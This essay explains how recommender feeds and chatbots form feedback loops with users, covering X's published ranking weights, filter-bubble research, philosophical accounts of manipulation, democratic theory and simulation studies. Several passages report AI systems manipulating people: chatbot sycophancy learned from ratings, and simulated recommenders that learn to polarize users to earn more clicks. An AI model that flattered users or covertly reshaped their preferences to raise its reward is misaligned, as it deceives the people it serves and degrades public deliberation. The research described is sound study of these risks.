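# AI feedback loops and democracy: how ranking systems and chatbots shape public opinion and collective choice

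## How ranking systems and chatbots learn from the people they influence

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react. Recommender systems pick the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, and the products Amazon suggests. Search engines also select and order items, but the words a person types narrow the results. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude compose answers instead of selecting existing posts. Engineers train all of these systems on records of what people clicked, watched, wrote or rated. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes how some people think or act, and their changed behaviour alters the records and therefore the system's later output.

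In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out that people have always taken recommendations, from librarians, friends and television advertisements, but they think the scale and speed are now new. A few systems advise large parts of a population at once, record each suggestion and response, and can retrain on that record with little human oversight.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to charge for parking in its centre. A resident's beliefs are what she takes to be true, for instance that the charge would cut traffic. Her preferences are what she wants, such as quieter streets rather than free parking. An article that convinces her the charge won't cut traffic may turn her against it without changing her preference for quiet streets. Public deliberation is discussion in which residents give each other reasons and may change their minds before the town decides.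 Collective choice is the decision, which combines many people's judgements or votes, here perhaps in a referendum. A feed could affect what a resident believes about traffic, what she wants from her town, whose arguments she hears, or how many people she thinks support the charge.

### One turn of the cycle

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting anyone's reactions. Twitter worked more or less this way, with retweets mixed in, until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Laura Edelson and colleagues compared five platforms for the same institute and found that each builds its ranked feed in the same stages, by selecting candidate posts, ranking them, and assembling the feed. X, formerly Twitter,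 has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow those stages in some detail.

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and a search finds the posts whose numbers best match the user's, according to the documentation X (2026) released with the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's walk-through of the code, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand. Filters remove posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

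A second model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it, linger over it, mute its author, report it, and so on through about sixty reactions. Its main input is the user's own record of past reactions. The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

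The company gives positive weights to likes, replies and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post ranks lower if the user is likely to report it. The model learns the probability of each action from data.

Before displaying the posts it has scored, X lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, removes spam and gore, and adds advertisements. It shows about 35 posts, then records what the user does. TikTok's records are especially detailed because it shows one video at a time and can log how long each person watches.

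The record of users' reactions affects later feeds at two speeds. A new reply is added to the history that the model uses at a later visit, so the feed can change while the model stays the same. Retraining is a slower process in which engineers adjust the model's internal settings until its predictions fit newer reactions from all users. Outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models, and Pedreschi and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to studying the feedback loop.

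These recorded reactions are called engagement, and Narayanan gives a practical reason why the industry relies on them. A company may want revenue, loyal users or even a well-informed public, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment serves any of those goals. Engagement can be measured for every post, but it is still a stand-in for those goals, and the choice of stand-in matters. YouTube ranked videos by predicted clicks until 2012, filled up with misleading thumbnails, and switched to predicted viewing time. Engagement also does not reliably match what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for them.

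### A worked score

The example below uses two posts about the parking charge, with invented probabilities and weights. Post A explains how the charge would work. Post B says that anyone who supports it despises working people.

| | Post A (explanation) | Post B (accusation) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 8% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 2% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of "not interested" | 1% | 3% |
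| Score if like = 1, reply = 1, "not interested" = −2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Score if like = 1, reply = 10, "not interested" = −2 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

When likes and replies count equally, the explanation ranks first. The accusation overtakes it once a reply counts for more than twice as much as a like. At a reply weight of 10, the accusation scores far higher, although fewer people like it and more want it gone. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring accusations, because the software records only that a reply occurred, so an angry correction counts the same as a thank-you.

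Suppose 1,000 residents with these same predicted reactions open their feeds. All of them see B at the top, and 300 scroll far enough to reach A. If the predictions are right, B collects 80 likes and 100 replies, and A collects 60 likes and 6 replies. B now has more likes, even though a resident who sees both posts is two and a half times as likely to like A. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each post's likes by its number of viewers, but they can't correct for reactions that never took place, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items receive feedback. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) found that, in a simulated online shop, repeated retraining on customers' purchases generally concentrated sales on fewer items. Whether the customers also grew more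 alike depended on which recommender the shop used.

Ranking formulas have given some kinds of engagement far more weight than others. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A list in Social Media Today gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes 2026 code in which a reply has ten times the weight of a like. The ranking system multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action, so a tenfold weight doesn't make one reply worth ten likes. Because replies are rarer than likes, they need a larger weight to affect the score much.

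Negative weights matter as much as positive ones. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), Peter Mick's commentary on X's December release, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72, nearly 79 times the weight of a like. A penalty that large can cancel the advantage a post gains by provoking argument. In the parking example, with replies still weighted at 10, the explanation returns to first place once the "not interested" weight falls below −34, so a single weight is poor evidence of what a feed favours.

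Even the full list of weights doesn't show what the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), argued that any political tilt in X's feed is now in the trained model and no longer in code that outsiders could read. He said the model has learned from past reactions that posts that attract attention are worth showing.

### Three loops

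The most familiar loop runs between a system and one user. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes how it would work in theory. A user engages with some kinds of content more than others, so the recommender shows her more of them. Her views drift towards what she sees, she becomes more selective about what she engages with, and the cycle repeats. The recommender controls only how her engagement affects what she is shown. The other steps depend on her psychology and on everything else in her life.

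Her views may not have drifted. If she has always cared about parking, her feed can fill with posts about it because the system has learned of that interest, without changing her views. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) therefore treats a recommendation's effect on a person's opinion and its effect on the model's training data as separate loops. They are easy to confuse from outside because either can lead to more posts about parking in her feed.

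Another loop runs between the ranking and the people who write posts, who see which of their posts spread and write more like them. The incentive is strong because attention is so uneven. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which a TikTok account's most viewed video had, on average, 64 times the views of its median one. He also notes that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Companies then adjust the ranking in response. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post is supposed to lose its points for predicted replies, though he could not confirm from the public code that the rule was live. This loop also affects people who avoid ranked feeds, because a chronological feed still includes posts written with the ranking in mind.

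The feedback loop around a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, involves a whole population. A company first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. People then rate its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree with or flatter its users, which researchers call sycophancy. Users then publish text that the model drafted, and some of it enters the training data of later models. A reply on X first affects the replier's own feed, whereas ratings from a modest number of people can change a chatbot's answers to everyone.

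Pedreschi and colleagues warn that chatbots may get worse as companies retrain them on more machine-written text. For democracy, the loss of variety may matter more than the loss of quality. If many citizens draft their letters and comments with the same few models, later models will learn about public opinion partly from text that earlier models worded. This is a conjecture, and it is hard to test because researchers have no comparable population that chatbots haven't influenced.

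### From filter bubbles to feedback loops

Stray and colleagues trace worries of this kind to the 1950s, when the novelist Philip K. Dick imagined a "homeostatic newspaper" and Joseph Klapper described mass communication as an agent of reinforcement. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "echo chamber" for settings where people mostly hear their own views repeated. In 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser gave the worry its best-known name, the "filter bubble". Pariser had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. The uprising appeared on one friend's first page of results but not on another's. When the journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar with five people of differing politics, the results barely varied. Both tests were too small to settle much.

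Work on echo chambers tends to stress how people choose their own company, and work on filter bubbles stresses how software selects what they see, but researchers have never agreed on the boundary between the two. Pariser described the filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". Later authors redefined it as a network that leaves out relevant voices, a group that prefers to talk among itself, or a fall over time in the diversity of recommendations. Studies also measure it differently. Stray and colleagues list one that computed the distance between neighbours' opinions in a simulated network, another that tracked how much of a person's news browsing went to sites of the opposite slant, and a third that averaged the slant of the videos YouTube recommended. Somebody whose YouTube recommendations lean hard to the left but who reads a conservative newspaper online every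 morning is in a bubble by the YouTube measure but not by the browsing measure.

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) covered 129 studies and found that a study's method largely predicted its result. Studies of who connects with whom often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of everything people read and watch, across many media, tended to challenge it. Both findings can be right, since a person may have like-minded friends online and still get most of her news elsewhere.

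Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, observes that if typical bubble models were right, people would have radicalised fully within a short time, but after many years of ranked feeds most have not. He offers several reasons. Some loops correct themselves, as when users get bored with recommendations that have become too similar and drift away. Repeated exposure has less and less effect because attitudes can become only so extreme. Friends, editors and events also influence people from outside the loop. Runaway cases are still possible, and Trilling cites the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, which researchers have linked to social media dynamics, but he does not think such disasters show how feedback loops typically behave.

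Stray and colleagues proposed replacing metaphors such as "bubble" with measurements of what users engage with, what the system shows them, what they think, and how each affects the next. They found some evidence for every link, though the effects were mostly small or dependent on context. They knew of no study that had connected all the links into a complete loop on a real platform, and the only one that modelled them all was a simulation. "Feedback loop" can also mean as many different things as "bubble" if each team again picks its own measures.

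Their solution was to choose the measures in advance. To test whether a video site pushes people towards violent extremism, for example, researchers would rate how extreme each video is, record how often users watch at least two minutes of a recommended video, and survey those users' sympathy for political violence. Separate experiments would then test each link. A browser extension could engage with extreme videos in the background and log what the site recommends next. The link from thought to engagement is hard to test directly, because that would mean deliberately changing what people think, which is difficult and, when the subject is violence, very hard to justify.

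## What counts as manipulating a preference, and why it matters to democracy

A feed can change what people want without manipulating them, and philosophers disagree about when such a change counts as manipulation. Suppose that in January a voter named Ana votes mainly on housing and rarely thinks about crime. She pauses over a few videos of break-ins, the feed shows her more, and by December she votes mainly on crime. Crime in her town has not changed, and nobody at the company set out to worry her. If the feed did not just reveal an interest she already had, Ana has undergone an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants that would not have happened without the system's choices.

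Some of this may be a change in what Ana believes about crime rather than in what she wants. Researchers often use "preference" loosely for both, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) acknowledge in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known definition of manipulation, which is influencing a person's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. She can usually tell when someone is persuading her by giving her reasons to weigh, or coercing her by leaving her only one acceptable option. Lying counts as manipulation because the liar uses a false belief to steer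 her without her knowledge.

Ana's feed fits part of this definition. She knows that software picks her videos, but not that her own pauses led it to show her break-ins, and frightening footage plausibly exploits a tendency to attend to threats. But according to *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, most philosophers think a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something, and algorithms don't seem to intend anything. The definition would fit easily if a political campaign had bought the videos as advertisements and aimed them at anxious people late at night.

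*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes a legal solution to this problem, which is to consider the aims of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. A company that knew its ranking made people fearful would then be responsible even if fear was never the goal. Christiano (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*. He describes a kind of manipulation in which someone starts a process that exploits flaws in many people's reasoning and either intends or welcomes the result, even if it works on only a few of them. Those few must also not be to blame for being taken in. Ana's feed qualifies if executives know that frightening clips cloud people's judgement and are pleased with the extra viewing.

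Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In an example he borrows, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but guilt still makes her cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues would say that he tried to manipulate her and failed, because she could take his tactic into account when she decided. That is hard to accept, since his tactic made her cancel the trip.

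Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that doesn't aim to show people reasons. He first called this "careless" influence but dropped the word because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it suggested that manipulators are lazy. On this view, Ana's feed does manipulate her, because the software shows her videos it predicts she will watch, whether or not they give her any reason to care about crime. Publishing the code wouldn't change that. The drawback is that almost any engagement-ranked feed would count as manipulative, including one that recommends songs.

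Researchers still base definitions of manipulation on hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. Under this definition, both the method and the goal must be secret. Ana's feed might not count, because most people know that video sites are designed to keep them watching.

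### Four tests

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a system could manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They break manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and look for ways to measure each.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would earn it more reward in training. Suppose a cooking video would hold Ana for 10 minutes tonight and leave her habits alone, so that she watches 10 minutes every night. A break-in video would hold her for only 8 minutes tonight, but it would leave her worried enough to watch 12 minutes on each later night. Over one night the cooking video wins, 10 to 8. Over thirty nights the break-in video wins, 356 minutes to 300. A recommender that engineers train to maximise the monthly total therefore gains by changing Ana, along this path:

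video shown tonight → Ana's concern about crime → minutes watched on later nights

Training only on tonight's viewing removes this path, but the danger may remain. Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust such systems, and may select for the same effect without noticing if they keep the versions that raise long-term profits.

A system doesn't necessarily act on its incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. One test they discuss is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Engineers could simulate an Ana whose concern about crime never grows, whatever she watches. If a feed retrained on her stopped showing break-ins, the original feed had been showing them because of their effect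 on her concern. If it kept showing them because she watches them anyway, the change in the real Ana was a side effect. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a commercial feed, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. Intent also matters in law because the European Union's AI Act prohibits "purposefully" manipulative techniques, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains.

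Covertness is hard to measure because Ana may not know that a ranking system exists, how it chooses, or what its engineers trained it to do, and it is unclear which of these matters. Asking her whether the feed changed her could also prompt her to say yes. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about an influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows and doesn't agree, they call it coercion. The daughter who cancelled her trip fits neither description well, because her father took away none of her options.

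Harm is the most political of the four. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Ana may now be afraid to walk home, or she may have bought a decent lock after years of ignoring a real risk. Voters who disagree about crime will also disagree about whether her new priorities harm her. Susser and colleagues avoid this argument by saying the harm lies in how she came to decide. In their view, even manipulation for her own good does her some harm, though a large enough benefit could justify it.

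These tests don't give a single answer about whether Ana's feed manipulates her. The incentive is the easiest to act on, because the company can examine and change its training setup without first settling what the software intended or whether Ana is worse off. Carroll and colleagues also expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives.

### The baseline problem

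People's preferences always have social causes. Parents, friends, newspapers and a burglary next door could all have made Ana care more about crime, and few people would call all of these influences illegitimate. People also naturally change over time, often for the better, and a maths tutoring program has to change its pupils' beliefs to be useful. One proposal, which treats any significant change from a person's starting point as manipulation, is therefore too broad.

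A more promising approach is to compare Ana with the person she would have become without the recommender, but "without" could mean several things. Suppose her concern about crime, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises from 4 in January to 7 in December. With randomly chosen videos it would have stayed at 4, so the feed added 3 points. With a chronological feed, in which her brother reposts police bulletins, it would have reached 6, so the feed added 1. With no feed at all, she would have spent her evenings watching local television news and reached 8, so the feed lowered her concern by 1. Carroll and colleagues list random, chronological and absent feeds, along with a competitor's recommender, as possible baselines, and the data don't show which one is right. Some researchers have trained simulated recommenders with a penalty for moving users away from a baseline, but what the penalty protects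 depends on the baseline they choose.

Even an agreed baseline would show only what caused the change. If television would have frightened Ana just as much, the feed made no difference to her level of concern, but that doesn't make the concern legitimate. People may also become more partisan or less informed without a recommender's influence, and preserving those "natural" changes wouldn't by itself make a recommender neutral.

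### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin conclude that welcome changes in preference can be distinguished from unwelcome ones by meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, but not by what caused the changes. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would welcome a recommender that gradually removed the dislike. People also have preferences about how they change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls "preference-change preferences". Ana might be happy to learn about crime from court statistics but object to learning about it from frightening clips, even if she ended up equally concerned.

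On this view, Ana's shift is illegitimate if she did not want to become someone who votes on crime, or did not want to change in this way. A company could find out by asking. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of a change that has already happened. Ashton and Franklin imagine a recommender that asks for consent before showing something likely to change the user, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

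Ashton and Franklin raise an objection to their own proposal: a recommender could change meta-preferences too. By December Ana may think that responsible citizens worry about crime, and so approve of what happened to her. Relying on her January answer avoids this problem, but it ignores anything she has learned since. Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though they leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

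Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues with the story of Cordula, who uses an app that helps people throw off social expectations. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and on reflection endorses all of these changes. Klenk and Hancock think she still seems manipulated, but their general point doesn't depend on readers sharing that intuition. Whenever someone endorses a preference, one can ask where the endorsement came from, then where the grounds for it came from, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any of these steps.

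Other objections are more practical. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference, as when someone who loves football vaguely wishes he cared less about it. Stated wishes can also vary with the wording of the question. A platform that earns its money from viewing time has little reason to help people watch less. And some wishes, such as wanting to hate one's neighbours more, don't deserve support.

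Asking people what they want to want is therefore a better way to detect bad changes than to confirm good ones. If Ana says she wishes she had never become so fearful, that counts heavily against the feed, but her approval would count for less, because the feed may have produced it. Her approval would also cover only the effect on her. If thousands of voters gladly come to care more about crime, the people who lose an election as a result have not consented to that change.

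### Two theories of democracy

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that theorists have described democracy as a contest for votes, a struggle between interest groups, and a way of reaching decisions by voting, negotiating or deliberating. Two of these ideas, voting as a way of adding up preferences and deliberation as an exchange of reasons, lead to different explanations of what is wrong with Ana's feed.

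If democracy adds up preferences, a result has authority because it reflects what citizens want. Suppose 1,000 residents must choose between street cameras and a library, and would have favoured the library by 520 to 480. Their feeds lead 30 library supporters to switch, so the cameras win by 510 to 490. The count is accurate, but the council's justification has become partly circular. It bought the cameras because people wanted them, and some people wanted them because of a ranking formula. If the winning side also gained influence over the formula, it could help produce the preferences that kept it in office. Susser and colleagues write that "autonomy is writ small what democracy is writ large". They argue that we value elections because we think individuals can make their own decisions for the election to record.

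Campaigns and newspapers have always shaped what voters want. If every outside influence made a result circular, no election would ever have been legitimate, so this theory needs an answer to the baseline problem before it can be used to condemn the feed. A partial answer may be enough, because rival parties and newspapers at least pull voters in different directions, while one company's formula could push a great many of them the same way. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue more generally that structural objections to AI influence are stronger than objections to what one person or organization does to another.

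If democracy rests on exchanging reasons, people are supposed to change their minds, and manipulation is harmful because it interferes with that exchange. Ana may be unable to explain why crime now matters more to her than housing, and her neighbours can't respond to videos they have never seen. Christiano adds that manipulation can stop people from appreciating one another's interests, which is much of what public deliberation is for.

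The two theories can disagree about the same event. A public meeting that shifts 30 residents' support from the library to the cameras would count as a success for deliberation, though it changes the totals exactly as the feed did. A feed that only hardens residents' existing views doesn't change the totals, so someone who cares only about the count would see nothing wrong. A deliberative theorist could consider it the more serious case, because those residents can no longer learn from each other.

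Christiano's main concern is equality. Most citizens have little time or money to spend on politics, and those who lack good information are easier to manipulate than those who know what they want. Most of Amazon's book recommendations don't sway him because he knows his field. People who lack that kind of knowledge about politics are more vulnerable, and Christiano thinks it unfair to hold them wholly responsible when their working lives give them little chance to learn. If society divides into manipulators and people who are vulnerable to manipulation, the second group's interests lose out even though everyone still has one vote. Christiano concedes that research on how strongly algorithms affect political participation was still at an early stage when he wrote.

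### Organised publics

Some political scientists reply that both theories wrongly start with individuals who bring their preferences to be counted or their arguments to be heard. Most people, they argue, work out what they want as members of families, churches, unions and parties. They especially object to the attention AI researchers give to small, randomly selected assemblies, whose members deliberate as if they had no interests of their own and then disband. Democracy also has to keep losers taking part, and parties and movements do this by giving them a realistic hope of winning next time.

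These critics would rather study what the philosopher John Dewey called publics, groups of people who recognise that they share a problem and act together on it. A public also depends on feedback loops, in which members shape the group's aims and working together changes what they want. One example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes progressive churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others were pleased. The coalition survived, largely because its leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

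On this view, what Ana does next also matters. She might join a neighbourhood group and have to bargain with people who would rather spend the money on the library. Or she might stay at home as one of many worried viewers whom a campaign can reach with tailored messages, and who have no ties to each other once the election is over. The critics suspect that AI makes the second outcome easier to bring about, but they have not measured this and raise it as a question for research.

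Their argument is a good corrective to the idea that citizens start out with preferences that only technology disturbs. But manipulation is still a problem, since a group's leaders can manipulate its members. Organised publics also aren't always good for democracy, as the argument's defenders acknowledge. Civic associations in Weimar Germany, for example, helped the Nazis rise.

### Seven failure modes

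Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues look at institutions more broadly in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft hosted by the University of Toronto. They picture government itself as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the decisions. They describe seven ways AI could damage this loop, though such damage is not always a feedback loop itself.

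| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Is it a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on similar models, so public debate uses fewer ways of framing an issue | Only if later models learn from the narrower debate |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots adapt to each user and make existing views harder to revise | Yes, between a user and an assistant |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals outrun officials' capacity to read them | Mainly a bottleneck, though crowding gives everyone a reason to submit more |
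| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to make than to check | Mainly a bottleneck, though overloaded platforms rely more on engagement ranking |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators cannot reconstruct how AI-assisted decisions came about | No |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI systems take on the developers' values with them | No |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens' work and cooperation less, and so have less reason to respond to them | Yes, because losing influence in one area speeds its loss in others |

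Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe only belief reinforcement and power concentration as feedback loops. In belief reinforcement, the assistant's answers affect what a user believes and says next, and what she says affects later answers, especially if the assistant remembers past conversations. They accept that fears about filter bubbles were exaggerated, but think chatbots differ from feeds because a chatbot can respond to a particular person's doubts. They say this would harm society as well as individuals only if assistants displaced sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory became common, and companies put keeping users ahead of correcting them.

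Less flattering chatbots would weaken that loop but do little about power concentration, which could happen even if every model behaved well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this risk to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. AI could have a similar effect if governments and companies came to need fewer workers, officials and soldiers. They give two replies to the objection that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press: there may be less time, and AI may weaken the institutions that would have to do the adapting. The second reply assumes that power is already concentrating in the way they fear, and much of their case for this rests on historical analogy.

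## Mathematical models of systems that change what users want

Ana's feed could score higher by changing what she wanted because its engineers counted her viewing over a month rather than a single night. Computer scientists study this incentive in mathematical models and simulations. In a simulation, they know what each imaginary user wants and can replay the same period with a different recommender. The weakness is that they also have to decide in advance how each user changes.

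Many of these models use reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which software tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. In a feed, the action is the choice of a post, and the reward is a number, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The state is what the software has on record about the user at that moment, for example how many posts of each kind it has shown her and how many she clicked. The planning horizon is the number of future rounds that count when the software chooses. Engineers often set it through a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks each later reward (r) a little more than the one before:

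total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is 0.75, a click ten posts from now counts about 6% as much as a click now, and if γ is 0.999, it counts 99% as much.

The state leaves out what the user wants, which no platform can observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their states are identical, yet an article on federal politics is more likely to interest Alice. Users' wants therefore affect the reward, and the posts they see can change those wants.

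### A ten-round example

Suppose a user clicks mainstream posts with probability 0.5 and partisan posts with probability 0.4. Each partisan post in her feed raises her probability of clicking the next one by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. Mainstream posts don't change either probability. The table gives the expected number of clicks.

| Rounds counted | Always mainstream | Always partisan |
|---|---|---|
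| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A recommender that counts only the next click or two does better by showing mainstream posts. Showing partisan posts gets the same number of clicks over three rounds, and more over four or more. Over ten rounds, partisan posts get 7.5 clicks, compared with 5.0 for mainstream posts, and by the end the user clicks on nine out of ten partisan posts shown.

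How far ahead the software must look depends on how quickly her preferences change. If each partisan post raised her probability by only 0.01, the tie would come at 21 rounds, and with an increase of 0.001 it would come at 201. So a feed that looks only a few posts ahead has little to gain from changing people whose preferences move slowly. How quickly single posts change real political preferences can only be learned from data.

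### Learning to change the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's preferences as part of a strategy for getting more engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the incentive exists, and a system "exploits" it if the system would choose differently after being retrained on users who, like the simulated Ana, never change. In the ten-round example, a recommender retrained this way would always show mainstream posts, so one that shows partisan posts is exploiting tampering.

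Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether software would find such a strategy by itself. The recommender showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five simulated users, ranging from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post, a 10% chance of clicking a centrist one and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. γ was 0.999, so all 30 rounds counted almost equally. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on field research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization.

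The trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because no post could shift a centrist in this simulation. The same pattern appeared with users who were not included in its training.

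Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show that real people react this way. It does show that ordinary training can lead a recommender to exploit such an effect if one exists, even when that means showing unpopular posts for a while. They also tested a simple recommender that chose sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever had done best. It scored about as well as the trained one. They find this worrying because training kept producing recommenders that tampered with users when a harmless strategy was nearly as good. But it also means that a company in this simulation could have given up tampering and done nearly as well.

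*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how training software on the next click alone can fail to stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news feed can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict. The incentive to change its users or drive them away can be hidden, meaning that it exists but doesn't affect the software's behavior. A change in the training method can then cause the software to act on it.

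Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the software plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Software that counts only the present round should never cooperate, and with simple training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the software and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often cooperated, although each copy still learned only from its present reward. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better later, so the outer loop multiplied them. Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, failed the test by cooperating in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. It credited the current move with the benefit of having cooperated last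 time, because the two moves were usually the same.

A company that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the best long-term figures is also running an outer loop. But Krueger and colleagues found more failures when populations were larger and copying was more frequent, and a company that compares a handful of versions every few months has a much smaller population and copies much less often.

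They also built a small simulated news service, in which showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Interests therefore drifted under every training method. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and interests moved faster and further. This extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so less accurate recommenders may look safe only because of their inaccuracy. One remedy was to keep moving each copy to different users, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news service.

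### Drift without planning

A recommender can also shift users' preferences when its training doesn't reward it for doing so. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) call a user's interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began. This distance is ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, where μₜ is the user's interests at time t. Under weak degeneracy, the distance exceeds any given bound at some point but may shrink again. Under strong degeneracy, it eventually stays above any given bound.

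In their simulation, clicking on an item slightly changes a user's interest in it, and ignoring the item changes her interest by the same amount in the other direction. If clicking on a particular item adds 0.01 to her interest, ignoring it subtracts 0.01. At an interest of 0 she clicks half the time, so her interest stays the same on average. At an interest of 1 she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.005 on average each time she sees the item. At −1 it falls at the same rate. Small initial leanings therefore grow, even if the recommender is designed only to show her what she likes now.

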